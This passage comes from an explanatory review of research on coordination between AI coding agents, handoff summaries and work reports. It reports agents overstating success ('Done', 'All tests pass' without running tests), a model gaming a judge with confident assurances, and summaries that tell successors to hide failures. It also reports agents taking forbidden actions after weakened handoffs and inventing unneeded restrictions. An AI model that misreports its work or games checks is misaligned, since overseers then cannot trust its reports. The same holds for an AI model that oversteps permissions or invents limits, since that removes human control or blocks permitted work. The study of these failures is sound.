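| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

The best pairs succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that implemented both features. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, but the differences between the last two columns are not statistically significant.

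These scores don't show whether the agents had no need to communicate or needed to and did it badly, but other evidence points to a need. In the version of the study presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers working under the same constraints solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents solved three out of ten of the same tasks. Dividing the work therefore does not by itself cause the failures. Even when each agent could implement its own feature, pairs of agents using the best models failed about half the time.

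### Where to edit and what to build

The messages did help in one clear way, by significantly reducing merge conflicts in four of the five models. Git, the tool programmers usually use to combine separate changes, reports a merge conflict when two people have changed the same or neighbouring lines. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs solved 20.4% of the tasks with messages and 13.9% without.

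If an ordinary merge fails, though, the benchmark tries keeping both agents' lines, and then uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. After these steps, GPT-5 pairs were equally successful with and without messages. The messages had done a job that a simple program could do afterwards, so they were load-bearing for an ordinary merge but decorative in the system as a whole.

Khatua and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing spatial coordination (where each agent edits) from semantic coordination (what the code should do). The agents were fairly good at spatial coordination. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Runs without conflicts averaged 32.6 references to specific line numbers, compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. The researchers didn't randomly assign agents to plan first,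 so something else about those runs may explain part of the difference. But early plans were associated with fewer conflicts in seven of eight groups of tasks sorted by difficulty.

One task shows how agents can agree on where to make their changes and still get the code wrong. Jinja, a tool for generating web pages and other text, has a function that groups items by a property, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option called case_sensitive, off by default so that "CA" and "ca" count as the same place. The other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same line of code.

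The agents exchanged more than 3,000 words in ten messages, mostly about who would edit lines 1161 to 1230. To avoid a conflict, the second agent planned to include both options in its version. It then wrongly reported in its status message that case_sensitive defaulted to True, and the first agent did not correct the error.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that a single message about the default would have prevented the failure. But they also report that the first agent had already said the default should be False, and that the second agent's error was visible in its message. So the agents seem to have had the information they needed but didn't act on it.

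The instructions may also have encouraged agents to focus on the location of their code changes. They required each agent to prevent merge conflicts, give exact file paths and line numbers, and send a final status update before stopping, but they did not require agents to agree on default values or on how the features should behave together. Khatua and colleagues developed these instructions by studying earlier failures, and they report that better prompts brought only marginal improvements.

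### Needed messages that failed

A needed message can fail at several points, and the recorded runs contain examples of each. In a task on the image library Pillow, neither agent sent anything. The merged program crashed because one file loaded a second file that needed part of the first before the first had finished loading. A message about which files the new code depended on could have warned them.

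In another run, one agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer. Both agents then continued with assumptions that might not match.

An agent can also read a message and do the opposite. Two agents were adding data types to a library, and the first warned that their work would conflict if the second also added the guid type, a kind of identifier. The second replied that it would add the whole section, including the guid type. The merged program kept the second agent's version, which left out the curly brackets that the tests required. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Zhu says he had expected models that speak English to coordinate closely, but found their fluency often hid failures.

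Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42%, the most common case, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were failures of communication itself, such as missing information or unanswered questions. The researchers assigned these causes by judgement, so the exact shares are uncertain.

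### A promise about lines 100 to 104

The hardest case for a receiver is a message that it needs and uses but that is false. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 of a file, to run before anything else in the function get(). It later reported the work as complete, with a tick beside it. The partner trusted the report and built on it. When the benchmark merged the two versions, the check was missing.

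The partner needed this message because its own code had to fit with a change it couldn't see. The message also influenced the partner, which wrote its code assuming the check would be there. But the partner couldn't verify the message, because the sender hadn't included the new lines or a list of its changes, and the partner couldn't open the sender's copy of the file.

Khatua and colleagues class the case as a broken commitment. The published example shows only that the check was missing after the merge, and a merge can lose code that an agent wrote. This happened in another run, where one agent rewrote a section of a file and the other's additions disappeared without any reported conflict. Whether the sender wrote the check matters for judging its honesty, but either way the partner's code depended on a check that wasn't in the final program.

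A similar report had a simpler error. An agent said it would add two parameters, fallback_processor and max_batch_size, to a piece of code, and later marked both as done. The merged code had only the first, and the tests failed as soon as they used the second.

In both runs, the two agents shared a goal and would fail together if the report was wrong. But these models had not been trained to succeed as pairs, and an agent could write a tick without having working code. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents paste the relevant code into their messages, so that such claims come with some evidence.

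### When agents can see each other's code

In May 2026, the project's website, CooperBench (2026), reported results for GPT-5.5 agents that could fetch each other's changes through Git. Pairs of equals solved 51% of the tasks, fewer than the 56% one agent solved alone. Teams in which a lead combined the work solved 61%. The newer model and different software probably explain much of the improvement over the original 25%, so that improvement can't be used to measure how much seeing the partner's code helped.

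Access to the code also created a new problem in 32% of the runs by pairs of equals, where both agents submitted identical changes. They had copied from each other until both had the same feature, and the other feature was lost. Seeing the partner's work removes the need to trust a report about it, but the agents still have to decide which of them will combine the two features.

The teams with a lead also had a shared task list and a shared scratchpad. In tests on about 50 tasks, success fell from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46 without the scratchpad, and to 20 of 48 without the task list. These written records therefore seem to have been load-bearing, although removing a tool can also disrupt a system designed around it. But success rose slightly without a set of coordination rules that had made the lead keep asking its partner to mark items as done.

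Faulty tasks had lowered all these scores. *Relic* (2026) excludes the faulty pairs of features, which leaves 469 of the 652. On these, the best published result is 59.1% for pairs of agents working as equals and 74.4% for teams with a lead. But pairs also did worse than single agents on valid tasks. Of 47 such tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26 and a pair solved 13. A pair using *Relic*'s system, which enforces rules that agents have adopted after earlier problems, solved 28.

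### Two requests from two programmers

The *CooperBench* agents knew that they had a partner. But in a large company, two programmers may each ask an agent to change the same program without knowing about the other's request. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ParallACT to study this situation. It has 155 tasks of two kinds.

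In the 70 complementary tasks, the agents' changes have to work together. For example, one task requires two changes to Vuls, a security tool that identifies network devices and the software on them. One agent has to make it recognise a type of device called FortiSwitch, and the other has to make it choose the right software names for a device it has recognised.

In the 85 contradictory tasks, both agents have to change the same code. The name is slightly misleading, because one program can always satisfy both requests. In one task, both requests concern a function in Ansible, a system administration tool, that checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. One programmer wants stricter rules for names, and the other wants an option to accept names with dots, such as foo.bar. A single function can do both, but the solutions two agents write separately will clash.

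Mediratta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. In most two-agent conditions, the agents worked at the same time in separate copies of the workspace, and the researchers tried three ways of merging the results.

| Condition | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
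| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Free messaging | 20% | 63% |
| Messages at set points in the work | 22% | 71% |
| The same, with a separate inbox for each agent | 32% | 77% |
| Messaging, with the partner's request supplied | 56% | 83% |
| One agent after the other, in the same files | 54% | 77% |

Poor programming wasn't the main cause of the fall from 62% to 16%. When the agents were unaware of each other, one passed the tests for its own request 68% of the time and the other 92%. When both could run their own tests while they worked, they almost always passed them, but they succeeded jointly on only 38% of the contradictory tasks.

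Messaging helped a little. The best version was significantly better than no awareness on contradictory tasks, but it used about 2.2 times as many price-weighted tokens as a single agent. Free messaging was no better on those tasks than telling the agents about each other. With 50 tasks, a six-point difference is only three tasks, so the small differences in the table mean little.

Across six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools, tested on all 155 tasks, agents averaged 19% on contradictory tasks whether or not they were told about each other, and 24% with free messaging. On complementary tasks, free messaging raised the average from 58% to 66%, compared with 72% for a single agent. The agents often failed complementary tasks because they had chosen different names or data formats, which a short message can settle.

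In the Vuls task, the messages may have been unnecessary. Opus 4.8 failed when the agents were unaware of each other, because the second agent also wrote code to recognise the device. It succeeded both when the agents could exchange messages and when they knew only that someone else was working on a related request. This is one task with one run per condition, so chance may have played a part. But without the condition in which agents knew of each other and could not exchange messages, the success would have seemed to depend on messaging.

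### A poor channel or poor use of it

One condition tested whether the channel itself was the problem by giving each agent its partner's request word for word from the start. The agents still worked separately and exchanged messages. Success on contradictory tasks rose to 56%, compared with 32% for the best ordinary messaging. For the open-weight models, it rose from 28% to 48%. Either agent could have pasted its request into its first message, so much of the failure in the ordinary conditions came from how the agents used the channel.

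The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the instructions also changed. Agents now knew that someone would merge the changes afterwards and that both requests had to hold in the result. They could also wait up to 90 seconds for a message. In the ordinary messaging conditions, agents knew only that another agent was working on a related request. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing about the merge and the joint goal. No condition supplied the partner's request without a message channel, so the results don't show how much the remaining messages contributed.

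According to the message logs, Opus 4.8 usually sent its first message before it edited anything. But agents had to run a command to read their messages, and they mostly did this at the beginning and end of their work. About a third of the messages were never read, and only 21% to 23% were read before the receiver's first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the receiver had finished. An accurate message about a shared function is decorative in that run if the receiver has already written the function and won't change it.

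Automatic delivery would fix part of this problem, but *CooperBench* already had it and its agents still ignored messages. Messages also need to be specific. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a vague warning about a clash was about as useful to a working agent as no warning.

Agents in ParallACT failed mostly for reasons other than vague messages. According to a language model's labels, the agents discussed the code they both had to change in 88% of conversations on contradictory tasks, and reached a concrete agreement in 59%. Yet 61% of the runs with an agreement ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of the runs with an agreement succeeded. Sometimes both agents wrote the agreed design but used different variable names or quotation marks, which Git treats as conflicting changes. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

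These agents had often agreed on what to build but not on who would write it. When they had each other's requests, they named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of conversations on contradictory tasks. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. Naming an owner may not explain the whole difference, since it may be easier to do on simpler tasks. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which comes close to using a single agent.

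Agents that took turns without exchanging messages succeeded nearly as often as agents that were given their partner's request. The second agent started from the first agent's files, so it could see the code it had to preserve, and it alone wrote the final version. In the Ansible task, Opus 4.8 failed in every condition where the agents worked at the same time, even with the partner's request, but succeeded every time they took turns.

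When agents working in turn could also see the history of each other's edits, they overwrote most of the previous agent's work in 30% of handoffs, up from 15%. Judging from the logs, they often appeared to mistake those edits for failed attempts at their own task. Taking turns also makes agents wait, which becomes impractical when hundreds of them are changing the same program.

### A game in which messages mattered

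*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, June 2026) reports the opposite result on a benchmark called ALEM. Teams of three agents played a survival game where they explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some targets require several agents to act at the same time, and others require one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a short time. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and some information about its teammates, but every message goes to the whole team.

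The researchers removed one ability at a time from two models on the hardest setting. The scores below are percentages of the maximum reward, given separately for joint tasks and for the rest of the game.

| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint | Gemini 3.1 Pro, other | Gemma 4 31B, joint | Gemma 4 31B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abilities | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
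| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reduced or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Removing messages caused the largest drop on joint tasks for both models. It had much less effect on the rest of the game, where Gemma's score rose slightly. If the lack of messages had simply confused the agents, both scores should have fallen. The messages were therefore load-bearing for joint tasks and largely decorative for the others. Tessera and colleagues did not replace messages with irrelevant ones, and they tested only two models in one game, with 10 runs for Gemini and 20 for Gemma.

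The better team also used its messages to coordinate more often. Gemini proposed a shared target in 39% of its messages and coordinated timing in 36%, compared with 31% and 22% for Gemma. If two agents must strike the same rock in the same turn, a message naming the rock and the turn contains nearly everything they need. Two agents changing the same function have to agree on many more details, and small differences between their versions can ruin the result.

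Feedback is also much faster in the game. If an agent promises to meet a teammate at a rock and doesn't come, the teammate can see that and send another message. The coding agent that promised the check at lines 100 to 104 could break its promise without its partner finding out until the work was over. The game also rewards each joint success separately, so a useful message can raise the score even if later ones fail. In the coding benchmarks, one wrong default can cancel out everything the agents agreed on correctly.

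No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. A physical setting alone is not enough to make messages help much. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of joint planning in simulated physical tasks, agents with only their own view succeeded 36.7% of the time without messages and 39.6% with them. A central planner that received every agent's observations succeeded 48.0% of the time, so messages closed only about a quarter of the gap.

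## Handoff summaries and work reports written after the fact

Coding partners and game teammates run at the same time, so they can ask each other questions. At a handoff, the agent that did the work has often stopped, and its successor gets only what that agent left behind, such as files, a log or an account written after the fact. That account may be the successor's main source of information about the work.

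Some handoffs happen within what a user sees as a single session. When a long task fills an agent's context, tools such as Claude Code and Codex have the model write a summary, delete most of the earlier history and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. In other cases, the agent finishes and reports to a person or another agent, who uses the report to decide whether to accept the work or build on it.

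### How accounts depart from the record

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared agents' reports with the records of the agents' work. They took both from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They started with cases where a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. For 339 of these claims, the records showed what the problem was.

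| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", although the changes had not reached their destination |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A count of 14 open tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One possible cause of silent audio, presented as the established cause |
| Evidence from the wrong source | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a check of the previous version |

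A few claims had more than one problem, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

In the first example, an agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a program. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request was linked to an outside contributor's copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main copy. The developer asked about the conflicts that the pull request still showed. The agent tried another branch name, which changed nothing, before it found its mistake. It then uploaded the changes to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request was ready to merge.

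The agent had done the work it reported, but it drew the wrong conclusion about the outcome, because passing tests can't show where the code ended up. Yang and colleagues identify this gap between what an agent did and the broader outcome it claimed as the main weakness of the reports they studied. The developer didn't need the report here, because the pull request showed that the work was unfinished. A successor with the same access could also have checked, but would have seen no reason to in the word "Done".

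Because the errors that agents admit are not a fair sample, the researchers also took 435 work reports from randomly chosen sessions and compared their claims with the records. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 of those had more than one. A claim that goes beyond the evidence may still be true, so the share of reports with a false statement may be lower than 37%. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so their experience may not be typical.

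Training may encourage overstated reports. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that current rewards favour correct code and confident statements of completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure. They also mention Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. Nobody has tested how much of the overstatement in coding agents' reports comes from their training.

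An accurate report can also leave out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined the final reports of 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that saw only the report tried to list the types of action in the log, such as reading files or running commands. It scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

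Most of the omitted actions are probably decorative for a successor, which rarely needs to know every file its predecessor opened. In sessions where a developer later changed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. Claims that depend on an action that never took place are more serious. One agent reported "All tests pass." after twelve actions in which it searched the test files but never ran them. The coding partner that reported a check that was missing from the merged program made the same kind of unsupported completion claim.

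Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims are. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, but its judgements agreed poorly with their own on 99 claims, and it rated claims as supported far more often than they did.

They also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They turned the stated plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* into sequences of six types of action. Let LCS be the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, allowing gaps, and let |*P*| be the number of steps in the plan. Then

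divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

drift = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and edits one, but reports that it read, edited and tested. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so the divergence is 1/3. The report matches all three steps of the plan but only two in the log, so the drift is also 1/3. A positive drift means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

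Over 2,327 sessions the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But drift rose as agents diverged further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), and when they diverged most, their reports tended to be closer to the abandoned plan than to the log. This is reminiscent of rationalization in chains of thought.

The formulas produce part of this relationship. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so drift cannot be positive. This limit loosens as divergence grows. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but this does not remove the effect. A comparison with reports from other sessions would show how much drift is left to explain. The six action types are also coarse, so a report can drift without containing a false statement.

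Anyone who has the log can catch many of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, that gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the preceding log and instructions based on the four kinds of problem. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in the random sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The quality of the log limits the checker's accuracy, and a successor that gets only the report can't use the checker. Yang and colleagues also warn that agents trained against an imperfect checker may learn to evade it.

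### Taking over with and without the text

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested whether an agent taking over unfinished work needs an account of what its predecessor did. A Qwen model started 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test, if it got that far. This gave 181 handoff points. At each one, a successor received the task and the half-finished files, either alone or with one of three accounts: the predecessor's full log, free-form notes, or structured notes with fixed fields for details such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts.

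The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the median number of events (the model's actions and the results of its tools) in brackets.

| Successor | No text | Full log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% (99) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5% (49) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3% (175) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

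Every kind of text reduced the work, usually by a third or more. The effect on success was smaller. The full log helped all three successors, but the improvement from notes was statistically clear only for Devstral. The text mostly saved the successors computation, since they could read the files and run the tests again themselves. Under a tight budget, a successor might finish a task only because notes saved it 40 events. With more time, Qwen and Gemma could do nearly as well without notes.

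However, the files don't record which tests the predecessor ran or why it abandoned an approach. When the handoff came after a failed test, handoff text raised the success rate by up to 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. The full log made the first prompt much longer, with a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes, but it often saved the successor enough steps to make up for the extra length.

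KC and Budathoki told successors to treat the notes as historical evidence and to verify them. They did not plant errors in the notes or swap in notes from another task, so the experiment does not show what effect a false note would have had. A successor could have tested most of the claims, at least in this setting.

Successor agents depend more on text when earlier decisions aren't stored in files. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) built 739 artificial tasks of this kind in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*. In one group of tasks, an agent takes over a customer's order after another agent has made some of the changes. They compared several ways of passing on the earlier work to GPT-5.4, and counted a task as passed only if the agent met every requirement.

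| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The end of the transcript | 44.7% |
| A prose summary | 42.8% |
| A structured record | 52.1% |
| The full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state | 85.3% |

The transcript excerpt and the prose summary had about the same token budget as the structured record. The record had other advantages over the prose summary, because the researchers cut off some summaries to fit the budget and showed the writer of the record which fields some of the tasks required. On 429 tasks without these differences, the record's lead in average score was smaller but remained. Its lead over the transcript is less certain. When the scoring also checked whether agents had noted the order's status correctly, the other five models passed fewer tasks with the record than with the transcript, although most of those differences could be due to chance.

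The gap between the last two rows suggests that access to the original record solves only part of the problem. With the full history, GPT-5.4 had all the facts but still had to work out which decisions and changes were current, and it failed 42% of the tasks. An accurate account can therefore be load-bearing even for a successor that has the whole log. Errors in the account are also harmful, because a successor that relies on it to save work is unlikely to redo that work to check it.

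A successor may also fail to act on a correct record. In one task, the earlier agent had already updated the delivery address, and only a final report remained. Claude Sonnet 5 looked up the order, confirmed that the address was right and submitted the report. Qwen 3.5 Plus had the same structured record but updated the address again and never submitted the report. Li and colleagues examined runs by six models on each of 19 tasks in which the completed update was clearly visible. The models repeated the update in two of the 114 runs with structured records, both on this task, and in none of the runs with transcripts.

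Successor models therefore rarely ignore a record this plain, and repeating an address change does no harm, though repeating a payment would. Across a wider set of tasks, structured records raised the rate at which successor models correctly reported completed actions from 77.3% to 87.3%, but the rate at which they followed the rule on how many updates to make stayed at about 95%.

### Rules and permissions in summaries

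A successor agent can look up a delivery address or rerun a test. Claims about what the agent is allowed to do are often harder to check, because the rule may exist only in a policy or conversation that the agent can't see.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how restrictions change in a handoff. In one of their invented office tasks, an agent must send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewing agent, which sees the policy, correctly notes that this blocks the task. The handoff then describes the approval as a formality that someone will complete later and that should not delay the task past its deadline. The agent that carries out the task acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

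The reviewer correctly identified the restriction in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment. The researchers then varied how the handoff treated it. In the control condition, the handoff passed it on directly.

| How the handoff treated the restriction | Restriction weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval to a later agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
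| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Shortened it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Shortened it but kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |

The successor needed the handoff and had no access to the policy to check it, and errors in the handoff changed what happened. The researchers designed each condition to produce one kind of change, so these percentages do not show how often agents weaken restrictions in practice. The successor was also easy to mislead because its instructions told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats.

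The structure of the handoff strongly affected whether successors followed a restriction. Sun and colleagues ran 64 mostly weakened handoffs with two successors each, and the successors chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. They then added four fields stating that the action is blocked, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. With these fields, the successors never chose the forbidden action, and the share of runs in which they recognised the restriction rose from 6.2% to 99.2%.

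In a related test, a label saying that the action was blocked was alone enough to reduce forbidden actions to zero. Stating only which approval was missing left them at 73.4%, compared with 81.2% with no repair. The instruction to stop was the load-bearing part of the handoff, and mentioning the missing approval without it was close to decorative. But the fields worked because the researchers filled them in correctly, and an agent that already believes the approval is a formality could write that in a field too.

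Another remedy changes the successor's behaviour rather than the handoff. When prompted to check for visible authorisation, the successor chose the forbidden action in only 1.6% of runs, and access to a simulated permission lookup reduced this to zero. But the handoffs were as misleading as before, and a later agent without the same prompt or lookup would inherit them.

When agents summarize their own work, they also write in permissions and restrictions that the record contradicts. Chu (2026) measured this in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, using small open models that worked on records, reports and code. A hidden ledger listed which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed a named person's approval. At compaction the model wrote a summary, and its successor got only that summary and the general instructions, not the user's original request.

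On new tasks, 1.2% of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b contained a restriction that the ledger did not support. Unsupported permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. Two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed these cases, but they read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary included the approval, with a condition attached, but left out the withdrawal.

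Chu tested whether such sentences matter by restoring the task to the moment of compaction and rerunning the successor with one change. Two sets of replays, pooled after the results were known, covered 30 summaries that contained a false permission, with four runs of each summary per condition.

| What the successor received | Runs with an unauthorised action, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| The original summary | 24 |
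| The summary with neutral text in place of the false permission | 7 |
| The summary with neutral text in place of other sentences | 25 |
| The full history | 0 |

This applies message replacement to single sentences, and the third row rules out that any edit would have had the same effect. The size of the effect is uncertain. All of the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four types of task, and in a later set of replays the number fell only from 17 to 11 out of 48. In that set, successors with the full history still took an unauthorised action four times.

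A successor can ask for confirmation if it doubts that it has permission, but a false statement that permission was given leaves it no reason to ask. When Chu removed the false sentences, the number of runs in which the successor asked for confirmation rose from 2 to 27 out of 60 in one set of tasks and from 15 to 37 in another. Other edits also raised these numbers, but by much less.

False restrictions had a less clear effect. In the test Chu had planned in advance, successors asked for unnecessary confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 without the false restriction. Many of these restrictions had arisen when the first agent asked to publish to the wrong place and the system refused. Deleting the restriction did not give the successor the fact it needed, which was the right place to publish. When Chu wrote the correct permission into the summary, including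 the right place, the number of runs with unnecessary confirmation fell to 43, but the number in which the successor broke a rule rose from 8 to 18.

Many of the invented restrictions began before the summary. In Chu's development tasks, the agent had often already written in its reasoning that an action might need approval, apparently because its instructions included the vague line "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced this line with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. This change works only when someone has written down every required approval.

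Larger models have similar problems. According to Chu, OpenAI reported a case from reinforcement learning in which a model made up restrictions in its summary and its successor followed them. OpenAI also found summaries with instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. It flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and said better grading during training reduced the rate. In such training, a summary's writer and reader share the reward, so both can benefit from a summary that misleads the grader.

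### Errors over several handoffs

If each handoff loses or distorts a little, accuracy could collapse over a long chain, as it did in Ao and colleagues' experiment. Zeng (2026) found in *Faithful, Not Corrective* that this collapse is avoidable. Each agent in Zeng's chains received a description of a job with twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible and which port number to use, and had to pass all of it on. After six handoffs, DeepSeek-v4-flash had preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested. Agents in the earlier experiment passed on an analysis instead, which gave them many more chances to leave something out.

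A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, preserved only 61% to 82% of the facts, depending on the format. It did best with ordinary prose and an instruction to keep every name and number exactly. With a fixed set of labelled fields, it lost about 20% of the facts at the first step, when it had to convert the prose, but less than 5 percentage points more over the next five steps. With the other formats, it lost 14 to 22 percentage points over those five steps. Structured fields therefore helped preserve facts that were already in the right field, but they did not help the weak model convert the prose correctly.

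Stable messages also preserve mistakes. After the third handoff, Zeng replaced the name of the person responsible with a wrong one. Three handoffs later, the wrong name was still in the message in 83% to 100% of the small model's chains, depending on the format. The correct name, when left alone, survived about as often. The wrong name caused no detectable errors in the other eleven facts, but nothing else in the chain depended on it.

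No agent in the chain could have corrected the name, because the rest of the message contained no clue to it. A successor could have noticed the error if it had a staff list or went back to the original description. The same limit applies to the fields that repaired the restrictions in the office tasks. Fixed fields prompt the writer to include a correct statement and keep it intact, but they preserve a false statement equally well.

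### Claims that carry their evidence

Putting the evidence beside each claim can help a successor check an account. Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should name the version it concerns, the test conditions, the record supporting the claim, and anything still unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin froze when the user tried it. A better report would have said that the test with the stand-in succeeded and that nobody had tried the real program yet.

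In another case, an agent reported that a code check was "All clean". Its evidence was a line of output showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, but the tool can also print that line when it finds errors. A reader who saw the line could have spotted the problem. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports lead to better decisions. A successor would still depend on the sender to copy the evidence accurately.

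*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol for proof-carrying messages that removes that dependence for a few kinds of claim. The evidence comes from a log that the sending agent cannot write to, kept by a separate service called the signer. When a tool call matters, another trusted program runs it and reports the result to the signer. The agent attaches the relevant log entries to its message, and the signer adds a digital signature. The receiver can verify that the entries are genuine and unaltered without contacting anyone.

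The receiver labels each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report always stays unproven, however detailed it is. A claim fails if it is malformed or if the evidence does not support it. The protocol covers four types of claim:

| Claim | What proves it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tests passed | A trusted program ran this exact command and it succeeded | Whether the command ran any useful tests |
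| A person approved an action | Linked entries for the action, the request and the person's answer | Whether the approval still stands |
| The agent reached a website | A trusted record of a successful connection | Whether the agent reported correctly what it found there |
| The agent wrote a file | A trusted record of a file with exactly these contents | Whether the contents are right, or still the same |

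Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 were deliberately false or invalid. The receiver accepted 86 of these 712. It accepted 76 only provisionally, marking them as unproven and not to be relied on, and accepted the other ten outright. All ten cited an earlier test pass, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, and the mix of false messages does not reflect how often agents make each kind of error.

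The ten failures follow from the limits of what the protocol can prove. A log entry shows that something happened, but not that it still holds. The sender also chooses which entries to attach, so the receiver can't conclude from a missing entry that something did not happen. For example, a message could include a genuine record of Ben Mehta's approval and omit the record of its withdrawal. The receiver must trust the signer too, because whoever controls the signing key can create false records.

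The agent that reported passing tests after only searching the test files would have had no log entry to attach. The protocol would have done less to help the developer whose agent reported "Done". All 225 tests had passed, and the agent could have proved this if a trusted program had run them. But none of the four types covers whether the changes reached the right pull request, so a successor would still have had to open it to check. Most of the false claims that Yang and colleagues collected were about outcomes of this kind.
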